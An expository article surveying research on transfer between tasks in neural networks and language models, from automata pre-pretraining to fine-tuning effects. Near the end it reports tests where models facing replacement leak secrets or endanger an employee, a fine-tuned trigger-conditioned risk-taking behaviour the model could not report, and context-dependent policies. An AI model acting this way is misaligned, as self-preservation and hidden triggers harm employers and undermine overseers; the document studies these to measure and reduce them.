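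Attention layers can also be more useful without the rest of the model. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to copy sequences, then tested whether the models could find a value in a list of 30 labelled values. Accuracy was 80 percentage points higher when they kept only the attention layers than when they kept the whole model. A researcher who tested only the whole model could have concluded that copying didn't transfer.

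Lee and colleagues also looked for heads that do the matching step of induction. They used the repeated-token test and compared each head's attention to the token after the earlier match with its attention to the same position when the second half was a new sequence. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads above a set threshold as models with random weights.

The ratio looks large because Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 1% of heads in the random models would pass it. Twenty-two times as many is about 22%, or around 170 of the 768 heads in each model. Some of these may match only weakly, since untrained heads are a low standard. The test measured where the heads attended, but not whether they copied what they attended to.

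The test by Lee and colleagues shows that matching heads can develop without any text. But they ran it on models that hadn't yet trained on text, so it can't establish that the same heads later copied words. Ordinary language models develop induction heads without training on automata, which may only have helped these models develop them sooner. To find out, researchers could follow the heads through text training and disable them at several checkpoints.

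Lee and colleagues also tested models on text directly after automaton training. They replaced each distinct word token with an arbitrary automaton token, which removed every clue except the pattern of repetition. The model's predictions of this text improved early in the automaton phase and then got worse. The same happened when a model was trained on text and tested on automata. Training on either kind of data therefore seems to help with the other at first. The models could simply be learning to predict that recent tokens will appear again, which wouldn't require induction heads.

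### Why code and web text benefit from different data

Lee and colleagues measured the complexity of their data with gzip, a standard file compression program that replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. A file that shrinks to 30% of its size is more regular and easier to predict than one that shrinks only to 70%.

Code in their dataset compressed to 32% of its original size, and web text and mathematics to between 60% and 70%. Similarly, code benefited most from automata whose data compressed to between 30% and 40%, and web text from those whose data stayed above 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest that artificial data work best when their complexity matches that of the target domain. Code repeats the same names and constructions in rigid patterns, so training on simple, regular rules may be more relevant to it. Web text is more varied, so a model may need training on rules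 that are harder to infer.

This is a plausible explanation, but a comparison of two domains can't rule out others. Complexity also doesn't fully predict which training data helps. Automata with more possible cell states tend to produce more complex data, but the benefit from automata with 10 or 15 states levelled off as training continued, while the benefit from those with two states kept growing.

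The results for nested brackets also suggest that the best source depends on the target. Brackets gave almost as large an improvement as automata on code, but only about a third as much on web text. This is plausible because program code contains many nested brackets and blocks. How close brackets came to automata on code is uncertain, because scores for the models without a first phase varied by about half the size of the improvement.

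### Does the model keep what it learned?

Training on text lasts much longer than the artificial phase before it and can overwrite what the model learned in that earlier phase. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) argues that this happens gradually once text training begins. In its experiments, repeated training on a limited amount of text was more useful than training on artificial data. The paper argues that putting all the artificial data at the start is a poor way to use it, but doesn't reject artificial data altogether.

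*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on nested and crossing brackets before training it on English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish doesn't always help. So a result from one language or a few training runs may not hold more widely.

Lee and colleagues found signs that training on automata first has a lasting effect. After training on text, models that had started with automata attended mostly to nearby tokens in early layers and to more distant ones in later layers. Models without the automata phase did the opposite. The models that started with automata also kept their perplexity advantage throughout the 98-billion-token run.

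These findings may be compatible. A model could lose the ability to predict automata but keep heads that text training has adapted to a similar purpose. It could also lose the original mechanism after using it to learn something else. Testing the model on brackets or automata as well as text at successive checkpoints would show how quickly the original skill fades. Disabling the relevant heads at those checkpoints would show whether text prediction still depends on them.

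### Searching for better training data

Researchers designed all these artificial tasks by hand. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) used an AI model to write and revise programs that generate training data. A revision was kept only if a small network did at least as well on a target task after training on the new data. The networks had 0.69 million parameters. On text and code, they reached the same perplexity with 9% to 33% fewer training steps than networks trained on data from earlier, hand-designed programs.

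Some programs also worked well in domains they weren't designed for. Programs for two puzzles, stacking blocks and pushing boxes, prepared networks for text and code about as well as programs designed for those datasets. In the other direction, a program designed for Wikipedia text led to networks that solved 16% of the block-stacking puzzles, compared with 22% for the program designed for that puzzle and 2% for a hand-designed one. Results varied so much between runs that even the difference between 16% and 2% could be due to chance.

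Gu and colleagues then hid the puzzle from the AI model and told it only how well each program had worked. The resulting networks solved 20% of the block-stacking puzzles, almost as many as when the AI model could see examples. The AI model wrote no rules about planning, so task-specific data can't explain this result. Gu and colleagues conclude that general skills, such as handling nesting and tracking a changing state, transfer. That is plausible, but these comparisons rely on scores and don't identify parts of the network that both domains use.

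*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) tested transfer between two puzzles in both directions. In Folding, the model predicts where the holes will be after a sheet of paper is folded, punched and unfolded. In GridShift, it tracks marked cells as rows and columns move. Some models also learned to report the exact state of the puzzle after every step. Compared with ordinary training on the same source puzzle, this extra training raised accuracy on GridShift by 8.5 percentage points for models trained on Folding, and accuracy on Folding by 3.5 points for models trained on GridShift. It helped in all five runs in each direction.

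Gokul and Meher had expected the extra training to give the model a separate internal record of the puzzle's state. They used a probe to find eight directions in the last layer's activity that carried this information, and then removed them. Accuracy on Folding stayed at 88.2%. Removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.5 points, and removing the eight along which activity varied most lowered it by 15 points. Accuracy therefore didn't depend on the directions the probe found, at least in that layer. The model may have used the information earlier in the network, or stored it in a form the probe missed.

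## When does better performance elsewhere not mean a shared mechanism?

If training on one kind of data makes a model better at another, the two may share a mechanism, but other causes can produce the same gain. Each of these other causes can be detected with a suitable control.

| Other explanation for the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Earlier training left the weights at a size that speeds up learning | Scale the weights back to their original size and repeat the test |
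| The model has become familiar with the format | Test the same skill in another format; train another model on the format without the rule |
| The training data already included the target domain | Remove that domain from the data and train again |
| The model learned a second mechanism separately | Train without the source examples and see whether the target suffers; disable the source mechanism and test the target |

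### Larger weights can speed up learning

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, found large gains between tasks with no common rule. They gave each of 50,000 small photographs one of ten labels at random, so a network could only memorise the labels. After training a small image network on these labels, they gave the photographs new random labels and measured how long the network took to memorise those. Accuracy rose in an S-shaped curve, and they used the time at its steepest point as the memorisation time.

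After the first five epochs (passes through the data), each extra epoch on the old labels saved about one epoch on the new ones, even when the new labels belonged to different photographs. Training first on images made of random pixels also helped, and for some training lengths it saved more time than it took.

Yu and Guth then drew new random-pixel images for every epoch. Accuracy on those images never rose above chance, but the network still learned the later task faster. When they kept the photographs and changed their labels after every epoch, the network took longer to learn the later task than it did with no earlier training. So earlier training could help even if the network never succeeded at it, as long as no image was given conflicting labels.

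To locate the benefit, they kept one type of weight from the trained network and reset the others to their starting values. Much of the benefit survived if they kept only the last layer, which chooses the label, or only the six convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the image. The last layer's weights had grown 23.7-fold during training on random labels, and the convolutional weights only 1.14-fold. With a fixed learning rate, larger weights can lead to larger updates and therefore faster learning. Yu and Guth removed this effect by rescaling the trained weights $W$ to the size of the starting weights $W_0$:

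$$W' = \frac{\|W_0\|}{\|W\|}\, W,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This changes the size of the weights and leaves their pattern alone. The last layer's benefit disappeared completely. The convolutional layers' benefit barely changed after training on random labels, and became weaker but persisted after training on random pixels.

The pattern of the convolutional weights must therefore matter. Part of that pattern is the covariance,

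$$C = \frac{1}{n} W^{\top} W,$$

where $W$ has one row for each of a layer's $n$ units. It records which combinations of inputs the layer as a whole responds to strongly, but not which unit responds to which combination. Keeping the covariance and resetting the rest preserved some of the benefit, while doing the opposite preserved none. But the benefit from covariance alone stopped growing after about ten epochs of earlier training, so something else in these layers also matters.

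So useful structure can carry over between tasks even when there is no rule for a shared mechanism to implement. These results come from one small network and one set of photographs, and they concern the speed of memorisation, not accuracy on new examples. They are most relevant to claims that earlier training makes a model learn faster, such as those about brackets and cellular automata.

### From addition to subtraction and multiplication

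*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) studies a source task that does have a rule, and researchers know how networks carry it out. The task is addition on a clock with 31 hours, where 20 + 15 = 4. A network can solve it by turning each number into an angle on a circle and adding the angles.

The numbers being added are the operands, and an operand frequency is how many times the numbers 0 to 30 wind around the circle. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 1/31 of a turn apart, and at frequency 5 they are 5/31 apart. The network uses several frequencies at once. For operands $a$ and $b$, its score for a possible answer $c$ is roughly

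$$\text{score}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{31}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over those frequencies. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. A wrong answer can come close at one frequency, but it is unlikely to do so at all of them.

Subtraction can use the same angles, because the network only has to subtract one from the other. Multiplication doesn't correspond to adding or subtracting these angles, so the frequencies should be of little use for it.

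Sager and colleagues used two methods to train networks to add. Ordinary training produced concentrated circuits, in which the work was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer and about 84 neurons did almost nothing. Giving every neuron a learning signal of the same size produced distributed circuits, which used the equivalent of 254 neurons. Both types of circuit solved addition with the same angle method. The table gives the average number of epochs each type then needed to reach 90% accuracy on a new operation.

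| New operation | Concentrated | Distributed | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Networks that had already learned addition learned subtraction in less than half the time a new network needed, but only if their circuits were concentrated. They took longer than a new network to learn multiplication, by 50% with concentrated circuits and about 60% with distributed ones. Multiplication is a useful control because training on addition should have helped with it too if that training had just left the weights in a generally better state.

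Weight size is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two types of circuit, since their overall weight norms were almost the same. Concentrated circuits kept their advantage when Sager and colleagues tripled the learning rate or cut it to a third.

Spare capacity explains much of the faster learning. In a separate set of runs, concentrated networks learned subtraction in 652 epochs, but took 1,204 if Sager and colleagues first removed the nearly unused neurons. Distributed networks took 1,480, so those neurons account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of network. Spare neurons alone can't explain the fast learning, because a new network took 1,300 epochs even though all its neurons were free. They probably helped because the concentrated network could combine them with frequencies it had already learned.

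Better performance on the second task could therefore come from spare capacity rather than a shared mechanism. Researchers can control for this by removing unused parts of the network before training it on that task. To show that addition and subtraction share a mechanism, researchers would also have to check which neurons the retrained network uses for subtraction.

### Familiarity with the format

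A model can improve at one type of question without getting better at the skill those questions are meant to test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on True Detective, a related set of puzzles, stayed between 28% and 30%.

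The gain therefore seems specific to MuSR. The model may have learned how MuSR's puzzles are built, or a good way to work through them, since the answers it trained on included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. Topic alone doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy changed by less than 3 points when Spiesberger and colleagues instead trained on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's training data that weren't versions of the puzzles.

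Programming was an exception. Rewritten versions of half the problems in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, raised accuracy on another set, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%. This could reflect a real improvement in programming or familiarity with the format, since both sets ask for short Python functions.

A stricter control would keep the format and remove the rule. For Chan and colleagues' country questions, researchers could train a second model on the same wording, but with areas randomly assigned to the countries. If this model improved as much on a new kind of comparison as one trained on the real areas, the improvement would have to come from the format.

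### Was the target domain already in the training data?

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for problems that match test problems in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

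Even a perfect filter for duplicates would leave other material from the same domain in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* using CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP recognises objects in drawings and paintings well, and it still did so when earlier work removed close copies of the test images from its training data. But the remaining data still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images.

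Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images chosen at random.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first model did slightly better than the other on photographs, so it wasn't weaker in general, but it was less than half as accurate on drawings. Even that accuracy may overstate how much of what it learned from photographs transferred, because the filter was about 98% precise and could have let through around a million images that weren't photographs.

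Another common precaution is to use test data from after the model's release. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this with models that forecast series of numbers, such as temperatures or exchange rates. The test data couldn't have been in the models' training data, but it could come from a domain they were trained on. One family, TimesFM, had been trained mostly on Wikipedia page views. On average, it ranked 0.53 places above another family, Chronos, on new page views, but only 0.09 places above it on other data.

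All the models forecast the same series, so some series being easier than others can't explain why TimesFM does better on page views. But TimesFM might suit page views for a reason other than having trained on them, such as its design. Retraining it without page views would show whether the training data is the reason.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, did run this kind of control. They trained models on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mix English with the other language. Without those documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Restoring only the documents that contain translations, about 0.3% of the data, raised the score to 20.2. Most of the models' ability to translate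 therefore came from examples of translation. Removing all the mixed-language documents lowered scores for answering questions across languages by about 10% and changed those for understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

Some older results on transfer between languages may reflect training on the other languages rather than a shared mechanism. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) reports that supposedly English models were trained on a considerable amount of text in other languages, and that they transferred better to languages that made up more of their training data. It suggests retraining on text verified to be all English to confirm the cause.

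### Learning where "any" and "ever" can go

General knowledge of a language can also improve performance. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to separate this effect from transfer between related rules. The paper studies words like "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts. "Nobody has ever been there" is fine, but "Somebody has ever been there" isn't. It treats nine of these contexts, including negation, questions, conditionals and superlatives, as separate tasks.

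Small language models were trained on Wikipedia and tested at over 700 checkpoints. For example, a model passed one item if it gave "ever" a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes".

The models needed fewer examples to learn rarer contexts, with a correlation of 0.89 between a context's frequency and the number of examples needed. Transfer from common contexts to rare ones could explain this pattern, but it could also arise without transfer. Suppose general knowledge of English made every context learnable after 500,000 sentences. By then a model would have seen about 3,560 examples with "not" and only 50 simple questions, so it would seem to learn questions from far fewer examples.

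Weber and colleagues therefore made nine more versions of the training text. Each version kept "any", "ever" and similar expressions in only one of nine contexts. In the other eight, neutral sentences of the same length replaced the sentences that used these expressions. A model trained on one of these versions still learned English in general, but it could learn how to use these expressions from only one context.

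They compared the two kinds of model by the area between their learning curves. If $A_{\text{all}}(t, c)$ and $A_{\text{one}}(t, c)$ are the accuracies on context $c$ at checkpoint $t$, the area is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$\text{AbC}(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(A_{\text{all}}(t, c) - A_{\text{one}}(t, c)\big),$$

where $T$ is the point by which both models have reached 95% of their own final accuracy. A lead of 10 percentage points over 50 checkpoints counts the same as a lead of 5 points over 100. Learning speed alone would be misleading here, because a model that never gets beyond guessing reaches its final accuracy immediately.

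In seven of the nine contexts, the models trained on all the contexts learned faster and ended up more accurate. The gains were generally larger in rarer contexts. This is good evidence that examples from one context helped with others, beyond what the models learned from English in general.

Better performance elsewhere is weaker evidence of a single mechanism when the models were trained on different amounts of data. The model that kept only simple questions was trained on fewer than 1% of the examples in the full text, so it may have learned too little about the words themselves. Weber and colleagues think variety mattered more than quantity, because the restricted models usually levelled off at a lower accuracy even with more examples. Comparing models trained on equal numbers of examples would test this.

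### When failure is misleading

A model can also have a mechanism that works in the target domain and still fail the test. Sager and colleagues found that the distributed addition networks learned subtraction no faster than new networks. But when the same networks were retrained to add two numbers and then add 7, which requires the same internal angles and a different final step, they learned the task in 224 epochs, compared with 1,356 for new networks. A researcher who tested only subtraction would have missed what the networks could reuse. Testing in both directions can help for the same reason, since circuits often transfer in only one.

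The choice of task also mattered in Shao and colleagues' study. A model trained without mixed-language documents translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German with "family" in place of "kids". The models trained this way had lost much of the matching between individual words, but their internal representations of whole sentences still largely matched across languages. A translation test alone would greatly understate how connected the two languages were in these models.

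A test can also be too hard to show whether a mechanism transferred. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective before the extra training, barely above the roughly 24% expected from guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore call the flat score weak evidence against transfer, and recommend control tests on which the model scores well above chance. Each score also had a standard error of about 3.3 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

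A mechanism can seem absent in a new domain because unfamiliar input disrupts an earlier stage of processing. For example, if a model splits a variable name into unusual tokens, its copying heads may not match the second mention to the first. Researchers can check this by keeping the problem's structure but changing its surface, for instance by using the names from the prose in the program.

A shortcut can also override a working mechanism. For example, a model that should copy the variable `userLamp` might write `userName` out of habit. Replacing the variable with an invented one like `zorbLamp` would weaken that habit. If the model copies `zorbLamp` correctly, copying does work in code.

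The same can happen during training. Sager and colleagues cite 2023 work by Neel Nanda and others, who tracked a network as it formed the angle method for addition, before its accuracy on new sums rose.

Another test for a hidden mechanism is to train the model on a few target examples and see whether it learns faster than a model without the source training. But Yu and Guth's results show that larger weights alone can speed up learning, so this test also needs the rescaling control.

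## Does fine-tuning in one domain change the strategy used in others?

A language model has many strategies by the end of its general training. Fine-tuning it on mathematics or polite conversation may add new ones, or may only change which of the existing ones it uses. Either change can affect domains that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on answers written by people or by another model. The model learns to predict each token of those answers, with the same loss as in its general training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, usually several per problem, and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

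Either method can raise a score by building a new mechanism, by making an existing one more reliable, or by making the model use an existing one more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, isolate the last possibility by treating each answer as two choices: the model picks a strategy, then carries it out. If $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability of picking strategy $z$ on problem $x$, and $R(x, z)$ is how often that strategy then succeeds, accuracy is

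$$R(x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\, R(x, z).$$

Suppose algebra solves a problem 90% of the time and trial and error never solves it. A model that picks algebra in 20% of its attempts gets 18% right. If fine-tuning raises that share to 80%, accuracy rises to 72%, even though the model has not become better at algebra.

In their simplified model, such a shift spreads to other problems that the network represents similarly. For a single training problem $x$ and a new problem $x'$, the odds of picking algebra over trial and error change by

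$$\frac{\text{new odds on } x'}{\text{old odds on } x'} = \left(\frac{\text{new odds on } x}{\text{old odds on } x}\right)^{c},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the network represents the two problems identically and 0 if the representations have nothing in common. In the example, the odds on $x$ went from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. With $c = 0.5$, the odds on $x'$ rise by a factor of 4, so a model that started at 20% there now picks algebra half the time. This helps if algebra works on $x'$ and hurts if only trial and error does. The same shift can therefore look like transfer in one domain and forgetting in another.

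Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by comparing Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They had each version answer 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming 16 times each, then used AI models to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used just one of those three in all 16 answers.

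In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. This is weak evidence of a new method, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second set of answers from the original model would show how often this happens by chance.

A model may solve a problem for the first time after training without having learned a new strategy. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after the training. But if a model's chance of success per attempt rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. Someone who checked only a few of the model's attempts before training would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

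### How far from the training examples do the effects reach?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, moved coding problems away from the training examples one step at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, on 64 competition problems with solutions in Python. They then tested it on five sets of 64 problems:

1. the training problems themselves
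2. the same problems, but with solutions in C++
3. the same problems with a new story and the same inputs and outputs
4. different problems that need the same family of algorithms
5. other problems from the same source, chosen at random.

In one retold problem, a maze with cells that turn to lava became a pair of railway lines with segments that close for maintenance. A model that has memorised more also has more to transfer, so Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints that scored about the same on the training problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the problem.

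| Fine-tuning | Training problems | In C++ | Retold | Same family | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Imitation of the model's own correct solutions | 60 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |

After models were trained to imitate the reference solutions, an average of 17.6% of their C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues think the models had copied surface patterns of Python that interfered with their C++. The rate was only 6.8% when the models imitated their own correct solutions, so imitation itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

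Compile errors do not fully explain the gap in C++ scores, even though the gap in compile error rates is about the same size, at 12 or 13 points. The model that imitated its own solutions made few compile errors and still scored only 40%, so reinforcement learning must have had some other advantage in C++ as well.

The retold problems isolate what a model learned about structure, because they keep the structure of the training problems but change the wording. Imitation of the reference solutions and reinforcement learning each raised the score on the training problems by about 35 points. On the retold versions, imitation raised it by only 2 points and reinforcement learning by about 10. Most of what the models learned about these problems therefore seems to depend on the wording, even after reinforcement learning.

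The kinds of error suggest the same thing. Zhang and colleagues used another AI model to classify the failed answers and counted how many used an unsuitable algorithm.

| Answers with an unsuitable algorithm | Before fine-tuning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 116 | 62 | 44 |
| Retold problems | 177 | 172 | 125 |

The model learned through imitation which algorithm to use for a particular text, but almost none of this carried over to a new story. More of the improvement from reinforcement learning carried over.

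Each set has 64 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning also did better than imitation in C++ and on retold problems when Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model or trained on 256 problems. But with 256 problems, it no longer did better on the last two sets.

The model learned faster but generalized less well when researchers added hints during reinforcement learning. It reached 60% on the training problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but then solved only 22% or 23% of the problems from the same family, compared with 33% without hints.

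### Training on mathematics alone

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained models to imitate worked solutions from a set of 3.2 million mathematics examples, then tested them on competitive programming. Some were Qwen2.5 models that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens of general data, while others had the same design but started from random weights.

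The models that started from random weights control for data seen in earlier training. They had trained only on the mathematics examples, so any programming skill would have to come from those. The creators of the training data had also removed questions that closely resembled the test problems. Hassid and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, training on solutions to programming problems. The table gives the results for models with 14 billion parameters.

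| Starting weights | Fine-tuning | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training | None | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| General training | Mathematics | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| Random | Mathematics | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| General training | Programming | 0.0% | 60.3% |
| Random | Programming | 0.0% | 51.0% |

The models trained from random weights became fairly good at their own subject but learned nothing measurable about the other. This is good evidence that imitating solutions in one subject doesn't by itself teach the other.

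The zero scores of the models with general training are harder to interpret, because these models could solve a few programming problems before the mathematics training. They may have lost the ability or stopped using it. The test also required answers in a set format, which can greatly lower scores. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4% on a mathematics test under strict format rules and 62% when Hassid and colleagues searched its whole output for an answer. A model that had learned to treat every question as mathematics could fail the programming test even if its programming mechanisms were intact.

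Cheng and colleagues tested more subjects and included reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on mathematics with both methods. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen before | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gemma before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 76 | 88 | 87 | 81 | 80 | 83 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29 | 19 | 35 | 31 | 9 | 31 |
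| Science (GPQA) | 42 | 56 | 47 | 38 | 33 | 36 |
| Use of software tools | 31 | 4 | 23 | 43 | 9 | 53 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66 | 22 | 60 | 69 | 24 | 68 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74 | 25 | 66 | 77 | 49 | 76 |

Reinforcement learning usually did less damage than imitation, but with the same training problems, it made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better. Qwen could solve 29% of the programming problems before training, so its rise to 35% may reflect better use of existing abilities.

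Some of the losses after imitation may again be failures to produce a usable answer. On two tests that only compared the probabilities of the possible answers, the Qwen model did at least as well after imitation as before. The tests of tool use and refusals limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at length might reach that limit before finishing its answer.

The details of training matter too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model as Cheng and colleagues, with problems from the same collection. The model's programming score rose from 30% to 41%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the latter fell. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 public models with their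 earlier versions and found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a smaller Qwen model on science, logic or puzzles improved its mathematics, but logic and puzzles improved mainly with their own training data. The proposed explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in its general training, so many kinds of practice could help it use that knowledge. If so, how fine-tuning in one domain affects another depends partly on how much the model already knew about the second.

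### The same data can teach different values

Fine-tuning data often fit more than one rule, and earlier training can decide which one a model learns. Warstadt and colleagues found this in their grammar experiments. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with values in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic.

A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Between general training and fine-tuning, Li and colleagues added a stage that trains the model on artificial documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it.

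In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they care about low prices or because they favour American products. Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American culture.

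The first copy then preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese conversations strengthened whichever value the model had read about. Asking both copies about cheese would not reveal the difference. A better question would be whether they prefer a cheap foreign car or an expensive American one, because the two values favor different answers.

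Li and colleagues also tested more serious conduct. In these tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations, each with one question and one answer.

| Average rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
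| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The gap may narrow with more data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning did about as well as the combined method with many more examples. The spec also discussed self-preservation and fear of being shut down, which are close to the subject of the test. The result is therefore better evidence that good conduct can carry over from conversation to office work than that the model will also avoid kinds of misconduct the spec doesn't discuss.

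### When a learned rule is one constant vector

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in many domains without teaching it anything complicated. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a model seems to draw conclusions from its fine-tuning data. In one, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the riskier of two options in invented situations where neither option was labelled as risky, and then described itself as a risk-taker. In another, it learned the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and could then name the real city behind the label and answer questions about it.

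Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model through a small add-on to a single layer, then measured what the add-on contributed at different tokens. It pushed the model's activity along nearly the same line each time, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They therefore replaced the add-on with a single trained vector $v$, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activity $h$:

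$$h' = h + v.$$

The vector is the same for every input. Wang and colleagues added it at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only at the tokens of the code name in the city task. In both tasks, and in a third about unnamed mathematical functions, the vector produced the surprising generalisation at least as well as the add-on did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents ideas such as risk in a form that many of its circuits use, and that fine-tuning pushes the model's activity towards that representation.

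If this is right, the mechanisms that recognise risky options and describe a risk-taker existed before fine-tuning, which only made one idea more active. It would then be misleading to say that fine-tuning taught the model a rule about risk. In new domains, a rule such as "take the risk if the likely gain is larger" would give different answers depending on the gain, whereas a constant push towards risk could also affect choices where the gain is small. Testing the model on choices with small gains would help to distinguish the two.

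A constant vector can still produce behaviour that depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger. One vector was enough, probably because the network's existing attention layers responded to it differently when the trigger was present. In this task, neither the vector nor the add-on enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

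The explanation may apply mainly to narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The average change in their activations revealed the subject, even at the start of unrelated web pages. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace. The paper therefore warns against treating these models as typical of models fine-tuned more broadly, such as chat models.

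### When a model recognises its training data

Fine-tuning can also fail to transfer because a model behaves differently when it recognises the kind of data it trained on. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes a model as a mixture of policies, or ways of behaving in different contexts. Written as a formula, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ in context $t$ is

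$$\pi(y \mid x, t) = \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(y \mid x, t),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of policy $k$. Training may change the shares and leave the policies themselves as they were.

Suppose a model uses two policies equally often, one that answers correctly only when the question carries tag A and another that does so only when it carries tag B. The model then gets half of the questions right under each tag. Reinforcement learning on questions with tag A rewards the first policy. If the model ends up using only that policy, its accuracy on the same questions rises to 100% under tag A and falls to zero under tag B.

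The workshop experiment produced this kind of failure. The researchers first used imitation to give a model a mixture of policies, then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with one of two formatting tags. Training with either tag reduced performance with the other to zero. They built the mixture deliberately and caution that natural failures may look different, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often. In ordinary fine-tuning, the context could be anything that distinguishes the training data, such as the type of task or the apparent date.

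Researchers can test whether a fine-tuned model uses a skill only in some contexts by giving it the same questions with and without the features that distinguish the training data. If accuracy changes sharply, the model has the skill but doesn't always use it.

### Judging conduct from one domain

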